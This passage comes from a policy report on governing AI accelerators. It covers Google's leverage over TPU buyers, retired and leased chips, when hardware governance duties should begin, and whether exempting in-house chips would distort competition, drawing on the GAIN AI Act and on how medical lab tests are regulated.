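Google could also pressure a buyer by withholding software, parts or support. According to Patel and colleagues, the TPU's compiler, the software that runs its programs and the code for training across several pods were all closed-source in late 2025. But a buyer's existing copies would keep working if Google stopped helping. The buyer would miss repairs and improvements, and a small company might struggle. Anthropic, which employs former Google compiler engineers, could probably manage for quite a while.

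Buyers are also becoming less dependent on Google's programming tools. Meta now answers users' requests on TPUs with software built on PyTorch, the AI framework Meta created, according to *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* (Tom's Hardware). Buyers no longer have to rewrite most models for JAX, Google's own framework. The new software probably still relies on Google's compiler.

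Withholding spare parts would work slowly. An Ironwood pod has 144 cubes, each with 16 boards. Jouppi and colleagues note that it can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each, a popular size, and still have 16 cubes in reserve. Suppose Google stopped supplying boards and 3 percent of them failed each year. By moving working boards out of broken cubes, technicians could keep all four jobs running for nearly four years. (The failure rate is a round number for illustration.)

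Network equipment gives Google more leverage. The cubes exchange data through optical circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to direct light from one fiber to another. Jouppi and colleagues believe that no other company's AI accelerators use them. Oracle will connect its TPUs to each other with Google's switches and direct links, and to the rest of the data center with its own network, according to CBINEWS's *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (2026).

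A buyer that couldn't get these switches would have trouble combining cubes, but many of the links inside a cube are ordinary copper cables. A single cube running at half its peak 8-bit speed would take more than two years to perform 10²⁵ operations, which is too slow for frontier training. It would still work well for inference, because its fast memory, about 12,000 gigabytes, can hold a model with several trillion parameters.

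Dependence on Google is a real control on a company that wants to keep doing business with it. Oracle, for example, would be foolish to lose its supply of future TPUs to keep one suspicious tenant. For a hostile state that has obtained a few cubes, the dependence is mostly an inconvenience. Google also decides whether to use this control, and it may not want to cut off a customer that has paid it billions of dollars. To rely on it, a regulator would need the power to order Google to withhold support, and Google's sales contracts would have to allow that.

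### Retired chips

As accelerators age, more of them will leave the custody of the companies that built them. Jouppi and colleagues assume a six-year lifetime for TPUs when they calculate carbon emissions. On that schedule, the first TPU v5p chips, from 2023, will retire in 2029, and the first Ironwoods in 2031.

A retired chip can still be powerful. A full pod of 8,960 retired v5p chips, running at half its peak speed, would still take about 56 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. It would use more electricity than newer chips would for the same work, but that matters less to a buyer that can't legally get newer chips.

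For now, few companies would want a used TPU. The Information reports that TPUs have no market like the one for Nvidia's chips, and a Nebius executive told it that 99 percent of the demand his cloud company sees is for Nvidia's. This weak demand makes smuggling less attractive, but the protection is temporary because each sale gives more engineers experience with TPUs and the PyTorch software makes the chips easier to use.

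Leased chips need particular attention. The Information reports that Google has discussed special-purpose vehicles, which would be companies set up only to borrow money, buy TPUs and lease them out. When a lease ends, such a company will own thousands of chips it has no use for, and it may have no engineers. If a tenant goes bankrupt, creditors may want to sell the hardware quickly to the highest bidder.

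The simplest remedy is to agree in advance what will happen to the chips. The contract could require the owner to return them to Google, sell them only to a registered buyer or destroy them in front of an inspector. Any later buyer should have to accept the same terms, since the original contract wouldn't bind a company that hadn't signed it.

### When should the duty begin?

A law could require governance features when a company designs a large accelerator, when a chip first leaves its designer's custody, or when it leaves the country.

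| Trigger | Main advantage | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of every large accelerator | Early enough for new circuits | The company pays for the feature on chips it never sells | Chips already designed |
| First transfer of custody | Applies when the designer loses control | Often too late for new circuits, and companies may dispute what counts as a transfer | Chips that stay with the designer |
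| Export | Uses existing law and officials | Usually too late for new circuits, and adds work even when custody doesn't change | Domestic sales and resales |

The cost of the design trigger depends heavily on how many chips the company eventually sells:

cost per chip sold = extra cost per chip made ÷ share of chips sold

Suppose a feature adds $100 to the cost of every chip a company makes. If the company sells 20 percent of its chips, the total cost of the feature is $500 per chip sold. Anthropic's first 400,000 Ironwoods were to cost about $25,000 each, including their share of the rack, so this would be about 2 percent of the price. If the company sells only 1 percent of its chips, the feature costs $10,000 per chip sold, or 40 percent of the price.

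A design requirement would also take years to have an effect. If Congress passed one in December 2026 and new chips took two to three years to develop and deploy, the first compliant chips would reach data centers between December 2028 and December 2029. Noncompliant chips installed just before then could stay in use until 2034 or 2035.

The first transfer of custody is the best time to impose duties that require no new circuitry, such as registering serial numbers, identifying the buyer and installing special firmware. The law would have to define a transfer by who controls the hardware, because a definition that covered only sales would miss leases, hosting and seizures by creditors. Companies would test the definition. Google, for example, might keep legal title to a hosted pod and station two employees there, then argue it had never given up custody. To decide who has control, the regulator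 could check who can open the racks, move the chips and replace their firmware, whatever the contract calls the arrangement.

A rule that requires governance features when a chip is exported is the easiest to enforce because customs declarations and export licenses already exist. But a TPU sold to a bank in Ohio leaves Google's custody without crossing a border, and anyone who later smuggles it abroad won't apply for an export license. The export rule works best as an additional check on chips bound for riskier places.

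### Building in a feature and leaving it off

A company could avoid the timing problem by putting the circuit in every chip and activating it only on those it sells. Google, for example, could leave the feature dormant in its own TPUs. Before a TPU left its fleet, Google would load the firmware, register the new operator, and burn a fuse on the chip so that nobody could turn the feature off. The buyer would then receive a chip with a working meter or license check, even if Google had never expected to sell it.

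The 8tx suggests that this is practical. It uses the same accelerator silicon as the 8t, so the 8t presumably already had whatever identity the AMD processor checks. Google made more use of that identity in a later product.

The argument for including the circuit is that it provides insurance against a change of plans, since nobody can add it later. Google's move from renting out its chips to selling them shows that a company's plans can change within the life of a chip design. But the insurance isn't worthwhile if it adds too much expense and work. Every chip would carry the extra circuit, and engineers would have to test it. A dormant feature might also have a fault that nobody noticed until the first large sale, when it would be too late to change the silicon.

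Security is the more serious objection. If the feature can stop a chip, an intruder who learned to activate it might be able to shut down much of Google's fleet, including chips Google had no plan to sell. Petrie and Aarne insist that governance hardware have no hidden means of surveillance or control, and that third parties be able to verify this. Leaving a circuit off does not meet that requirement, because outsiders would have to trust that it is off.

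A saboteur could do little with a protected identity or a counter that firmware cannot reset, and these are the parts a later firmware update would need most. An off-switch is much more dangerous and is of little use on a chip that stays with Google. A reasonable design rule would therefore require the identity and the counter in every large accelerator, and leave out the off-switch unless the company was designing the chip for sale to places where seizure or diversion was a serious risk. Google could activate the counter on a few of its own pods first, to find faults before a buyer did.

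## Would exempting in-house chips distort competition?

If a law required an identity circuit and a counter in every large accelerator, it would burden both Google and Nvidia, but exempting in-house chips would leave that burden only on companies that sell chips. This would probably have little effect on the price of rented computing, because the simpler governance features cost little compared with the chip. Licensing delays and the fixed costs of compliance could distort competition more, and they burden small cloud companies most.

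### What neutrality requires

A rule is competitively neutral if it does not favor one way of supplying the same service over another. A bank that needs computing for a chatbot, for example, can use either TPUs rented from Google or Nvidia chips rented from a neocloud. If the law required Nvidia to add a feature to its chips but exempted TPUs, the neocloud's costs would rise and Google's would not.

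A law can treat in-house and sold chips differently and still be neutral, but it distorts competition if the difference in burden is greater than the difference in risk. A chip that passes through three companies is easier to divert than one that stays in Google's building, so a law against smuggling can reasonably require more evidence about it. With a cap on training, however, exempting in-house chips from checks would favor the companies that most need checking, because Google's training on its own TPUs is harder to check than a cloud customer's training on rented chips.

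### How an exemption could tilt the market

The most obvious channel is the cost of the feature. Part of this cost is the same for every chip, such as extra circuitry and testing. The rest is engineering work that the company pays for once. If that work costs $50 million, it adds $10 per chip for a company that sells 5 million chips and $1,000 per chip for one that sells 50,000. A hardware duty could therefore hurt a small rival of Nvidia much more than Nvidia itself. (These are round numbers for illustration.)

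Some features would cost very little. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) argues that a firmware update could add location checks to Nvidia's chips, and notes that a small team built a prototype in a few weeks. The foundation supports the bill, and the prototype doesn't show what running the system for years would cost, but firmware should certainly be cheaper than a new circuit.

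A governance feature could save a server seller time, and delays can cost the seller more than the feature. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server seller International Computer Concepts, told Martin that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November 2026 rule. He didn't yet know how much business he would lose. He also said his company would readily promise to install Nvidia's free location-checking tool if that helped customers get approval.

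Customers may also distrust a chip with government-required features. The Semiconductor Industry Association warns in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that rushing to require unproven security features could undermine global trust in American chips. There is some evidence for this. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip and cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. But Nvidia no longer expects revenue from China, so the commercial effect depends on how buyers elsewhere would react. A customer in Brazil who worried about American control of an Nvidia chip would have little reason to feel safer renting a TPU from an American cloud company.

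Finally, an exemption would give large companies another reason to build chips rather than buy them. A hyperscaler that spent $9 billion a year on merchant chips would save $90 million a year by avoiding a feature that added 1 percent to their price. That is a modest saving, and avoiding Nvidia's profit margin is already a much bigger reason to build. If the feature added 5 percent, the saving would be $450 million a year, which might affect a close decision.

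The exemption could also protect Nvidia. If TPUs lost the exemption as soon as Google sold any, Google would have a reason to keep them in-house, and buyers would have one fewer alternative to Nvidia. Google's expected revenue from TPU sales is large enough that having to add a cheap feature would be unlikely to stop it from selling them, but it might deter a smaller company from selling its first chip.

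### What would a feature add to the price of an hour?

Suppose a neocloud pays $30,000 for a merchant chip, including the chip's share of the server and network. It borrows the money at 10 percent interest and repays it in equal installments over five years. Tenants rent the chip 70 percent of the time at $2.50 an hour, and the neocloud passes the full cost of the governance feature on to them.

Each borrowed dollar costs about 26.4 cents a year to repay, and a year has 8,760 hours, so:

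extra cost per rented hour = extra cost per chip × 0.264 ÷ (8,760 × 0.70)

| Extra cost per chip | Share of the chip's price | Added to each rented hour | Increase in the rental price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.3% | 0.4 cents | 0.2% |
| $300 | 1% | 1.3 cents | 0.5% |
| $1,500 | 5% | 6.5 cents | 2.6% |
| $6,000 | 20% | 25.8 cents | 10.3% |

In percentage terms, the rental price rises about half as much as the chip's price, because the rest of the $2.50 pays for things like electricity, staff and profit.

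A feature that costs $100 or $300 has a small effect. If tenants rented the chip for 69 percent of the year instead of 70, each rented hour would cost about 1.9 cents more, a larger increase than the $300 feature would cause. With that feature, a customer that rented 10,000 chips around the clock for a year would pay about $1.1 million extra on a bill of $219 million, and would probably care more about which chip ran its software faster.

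If the features cost 5 percent of the chip's price, the same customer would pay about $5.6 million more, enough to make it compare suppliers carefully. At 20 percent, an exemption would give in-house chips a serious advantage. Sealed enclosures and separate monitoring processors could cost that much, but a firmware location check should not.

If a licensing delay kept the chip out of service for a month, the neocloud would lose about $1,280 in rent, nearly 13 times the cost of a $100 feature. It would save some electricity and might recover part of the rent by keeping the chip longer, but by then newer chips would have pushed down its rental price. Regulators who want to limit the distortion should therefore care at least as much about how fast they issue licenses as about how much the feature costs.

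### Operator duties can favor large companies too

Replacing chip features with operator duties would not remove the distortion. A hyperscaler would pay more in total than a neocloud because it has more sites, customers and chips to report on. But much of the work, including writing security procedures, hiring a compliance officer and passing an audit, costs about the same for a fleet of any size, so it would cost a neocloud more per chip.

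Suppose these fixed duties cost $2 million a year. For a neocloud with 5,000 chips, that is $400 per chip, or 6.5 cents per rented hour on the assumptions above. A hardware feature that added 5 percent to the chip's price would cost the same. For a hyperscaler with a million chips, $2 million is 0.03 cents an hour, and even $50 million would be only 0.8 cents.

Neoclouds mostly rent out merchant chips, so if a law required governance features on merchant chips and heavy paperwork from every operator, neoclouds would bear both costs. A hyperscaler with its own chips would pay only for the paperwork, and it could spread that cost over a huge fleet.

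The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) made a similar objection to the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let approved operators build abroad under security and reporting conditions. It wrote that the approval system appeared to be designed to create "a global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies. The association's members account for more than 99 percent of the US chip industry's revenue, and chip sellers prefer to have many customers. But its concern is reasonable, because the rule's security standards would have been a routine expense for Google and a major project for a company with a few thousand chips.

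The association also argued that one hyperscaler could use up a country's limit of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, and leave nothing for its competitors. This objection is weaker, because chips belonging to approved operators did not count toward the limit. A hyperscaler could have crowded out others only by buying under ordinary licenses. It would more likely have sought approval and then grown outside the limit, while smaller companies competed for the 790 million TPP.

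Exempting small operators would help them, but a company can be small in business terms and still train a model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, which is 10²⁵ operations. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 5,000 H100s could perform that many in about 23 days. A fixed size limit also becomes outdated quickly as chips get faster. The Diffusion Rule allowed each buyer in most countries up to 26.9 million TPP a year under a lighter procedure, which was enough for about 1,700 H100s but only 729 Ironwoods. Some of the association's members told it that their products' TPP had grown nearly fourfold in two years.

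A better approach is to keep small operators in the system and make compliance cheaper for them. The regulator could publish standard forms, let several companies share an auditor and charge fees in proportion to fleet size. Counting chips already takes little work at small sites, where about 15 random checks can reveal a large gap.

### How the industry divided over the GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act, which Congress considered in 2025, treated in-house chips differently from merchant chips. It would have made American chip companies offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Its supporters said it would secure the domestic supply.

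The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* required a license to send an advanced chip to any company based in China or another country of concern. The Commerce Department had to deny the license unless the seller certified that it had publicly offered the chips to American buyers for at least 15 business days, had no backlog of American orders and was not giving foreign customers better terms.

The Senate bill excluded products "designed and manufactured exclusively for internal use" from the certification that American buyers had been given first refusal. The exclusion was reasonable, since it would make little sense for Google to give buyers first refusal on a chip it doesn't sell. It was also narrow. A hyperscaler sending its own chip to a site in China would still have needed a license, though it would not have had to offer the chip for sale first.

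The word "exclusively" would have made the exclusion hard to use. Meta's early MTIA fits the description well, but Microsoft would have had to argue that running a cloud customer's programs on Maia is internal use, and Google could hardly have claimed the exclusion for a TPU design that it also sells. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) had no such exclusion, though a company might have avoided the duty to notify American buyers by arguing that it applied only to chips that "would otherwise be sold".

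Both bills also offered a more valuable benefit to "trusted United States persons". A trusted company could send chips to countries not of concern without certain licenses, as long as it owned and controlled the chips once they were running. It would have to prevent diversion, keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and undergo an annual audit or attest to its compliance. Entities based in countries of concern could own no more than 10 percent of the company.

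Amazon could have used this exemption for Nvidia chips as well as its own Trainium chips, so the exemption was neutral between merchant and in-house chips. It favored American companies that run their own data centers over foreign clouds and anyone who buys chips to resell. The Senate bill may not have delivered the full benefit, because it didn't waive licenses under the section of the export rules where the Bureau of Industry and Security puts its country-based chip licenses. The House bill named that section, and the Senate bill named a different one. The difference looks like a drafting mistake.

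The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act and that officials at Amazon's cloud business privately told Senate staff they did too. Reuters summarized the report but could not verify it. Anthropic was also in favor, while Google and Meta had taken no position. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* describes Microsoft's and Amazon's support as a rare public split between Nvidia and two of its largest customers.

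The cloud companies had clear commercial reasons to support the bill, which would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers for scarce Nvidia chips. investingLive (2025) reports that they also liked the exemption for trusted companies, which would have made it easier to build abroad and might have given them a competitive advantage. In-house chips don't appear to have been their main reason for supporting the bill.

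Nvidia opposed the bill, saying that its foreign sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025). A spokesperson also said the bill "would restrict competition worldwide" in industries that use mainstream chips, according to Gizmodo. Nvidia was defending its own sales, but the bill did interfere with a seller's choice of customers and not with a hyperscaler's use of its own chips.

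The chip industry's association was just as critical of an earlier draft. Its president told congressional leaders that nobody could comply with it in practice, because any American buyer could block an export indefinitely by expressing interest (Neuffer, 2025). He also complained that the draft would stop routine transfers within a company, cover chips for game consoles and force companies to publish confidential information.

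The Senate's November text addressed several of these complaints. It excluded internal-use products and chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centers, and it protected customer names, prices and delivery schedules. It also required interested buyers to take real steps toward a purchase within 15 business days. Neuffer's broader objection still had some merit, because in a shortage some American customer would nearly always have an unfilled order.

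David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), and Congress left it out of that year's defense bill. By November 2026, Nvidia's tone had changed, and it announced that it had "always supported first and best access" for customers in the United States and allied countries. At a Senate hearing three days later, Senator Jim Banks, who had introduced the Senate bill, accused the company of spending $5 million lobbying against it, Faisal reports.

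In the same announcement, Nvidia backed legislation to authorize the November 2026 rule on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States depends on who receives or uses the chips, not on who designed them. The exclusion therefore covers Nvidia chips supplied to Amazon's site in Singapore, but not those supplied to a Singaporean neocloud that competes with Amazon for the same tenants.

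Nvidia makes a similar distinction in its own compliance program, which requires neoclouds based outside the United States to use the location-checking tool. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for a partnership with the government. So far, both the rule and Nvidia's program burden foreign clouds more heavily, so hyperscalers benefit from being American, whether they use their own chips or Nvidia's.

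### Medical tests that stay in one laboratory

Medicine has long had a similar dispute. A company can sell a blood test as a kit to other laboratories, or a laboratory can design its own test and run it on samples that doctors send in. The doctor gets a result either way, but in the second case nobody sells the test itself, much as nobody sells the TPU when a cloud customer rents time on it.

A 1976 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over medical devices, including test kits. The FDA maintained that this power also covered tests laboratories made for their own use, but it generally chose not to enforce the rules against them. Many of the early tests were fairly simple, and hospitals used them in small numbers for their own patients.

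Laboratories still had duties as operators. Under a 1988 law known as CLIA, the government checks a laboratory's staff, procedures and accuracy, with inspections about every two years. CLIA does not require a laboratory to prove that a test's results are medically meaningful before offering the test. Kit makers often had to give the FDA evidence of this, so the cost of meeting regulations differed between kits and laboratories' own tests for the same diagnosis.

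In 2008 a competitor, the biotechnology company Genentech, then majority-owned by the test maker Roche, petitioned the FDA to hold laboratory-made tests to the same scientific standards as kits. By then, large commercial laboratories were running tests on samples from all over the country. Their tests still legally counted as in-house, but these businesses were very different from the hospital laboratories that the policy had suited.

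Theranos, the blood-testing company, ran most of its tests under this policy. Federal inspectors found serious faults in its California laboratory in 2015, after a former employee complained. The company later voided or corrected tens of thousands of results. The operator duties eventually worked, but by then patients had been receiving unreliable results for about two years.

In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule phasing out its hands-off policy over four years. It estimated that about 1,200 laboratories offered roughly 80,000 such tests and that compliance would cost more than $1 billion a year. Laboratories sued, and on March 31, 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down the rule. The court held that a laboratory's testing is a professional service, not a device, and that Congress had chosen to regulate laboratories through CLIA. The FDA restored its old regulation that September.

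The ruling suggests that courts may not apply a law about products to in-house use. A TPU is plainly a physical product, so a court might not treat it like a laboratory test. Still, if Congress wants governance features in chips that a company uses only to provide a service, it would be safer to say so explicitly. The precedent gives less support to a full exemption for chips, because laboratories were still regulated under CLIA, and no comparable American law provides for inspecting the operators of AI data centers.

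The European Union's 2017 regulation on diagnostic tests exempts hospitals and similar health institutions from most of the duties of commercial manufacturers when they make and use their own tests. The institution may not transfer a test to another legal entity. It must also have a quality management system, publish a declaration about its tests, review how they perform and give the authorities information on request. It will also have to show that no equivalent test on the market meets its patients' needs, but the EU has postponed this condition until the end of 2030.

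The EU's exemption for in-house tests does not cover those made "on an industrial scale". Applied to chips, that condition alone would exclude every hyperscaler. The exemption also requires that no equivalent product be available to buy, which Google would struggle to show because Nvidia sells an equivalent accelerator. The exemption exists to help institutions meet needs that the market neglects, and a fleet of a million TPUs does not fit that purpose.

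The ban on transfers is easier to apply to chips. A chip would lose its exemption when another company took custody of it. The other conditions are also useful because they require the institution to give up some privacy in return for lighter product rules.

### Exemption, identical hardware or equal assurance?

A full exemption would be simple for hyperscalers but would leave regulators with little evidence about their chips. Requiring the same hardware features on in-house and purchased chips would look fairer, but in Google's data centers a feature would provide weaker evidence on a TPU, whose firmware Google signs, than on an H100, whose firmware Nvidia signs. Google would also have to pay for location signals from chips in Iowa, even though a regulator could visit them there.

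The third approach is to set the level of assurance and let companies choose how to reach it. A regulator might require a 95 percent chance of detecting within three months that 1,000 chips were missing from a declared fleet of 100,000. Google could meet the standard by letting inspectors check about 300 randomly chosen chips at its sites each quarter. A company whose chips were spread among hundreds of buyers might find it cheaper to use timed signals and send inspectors to chips that didn't respond.

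| Approach | Effect on competition | Assurance about in-house chips |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Favors companies that build their own chips, slightly for cheap features and strongly for expensive ones | Little beyond the company's own statements |
| Identical hardware duties | Equal on paper, but hardest on designers that make few chips | Weak where the operator also signs the firmware |
| Equal assurance by different means | Closest to neutral if every operator can use every method | Depends on outside checks as demanding as the hardware evidence they replace |

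The same level of assurance could sometimes cost more for in-house chips. A regulator checking a limit on Google's own training would have less independent evidence from TPUs than from H100s, so it would need more inspections or an outside monitoring device at the TPU sites. Google should pay the extra cost, because it chose to design, sign for and operate the same chip. Otherwise, competitors that bought their chips would be at a disadvantage for being easier to check.

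The main difficulty is deciding when two methods are equally good. Companies would lobby for the one that suited them, and large companies can afford more lobbyists and experts. A regulator could limit the effect of lobbying by publishing a numerical standard, as in the example of the 1,000 missing chips, and by testing each method with staged violations. For instance, it could secretly have an operator move some chips and see whether the auditor noticed.

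The Chip Security Act already moves toward equal assurance, because it lets Commerce accept audits, signals or a company's certified count. But the certified count requires control by an American company or its subsidiary, so a well-run French cloud with the same guards, records and inspections could not use it on its own. If the aim is neutrality, the law's requirements should depend on who controls the chips and how well outsiders can check that control. An operator's nationality should matter only where it affects either of these, for example because American officials can't enter the building or question the staff.
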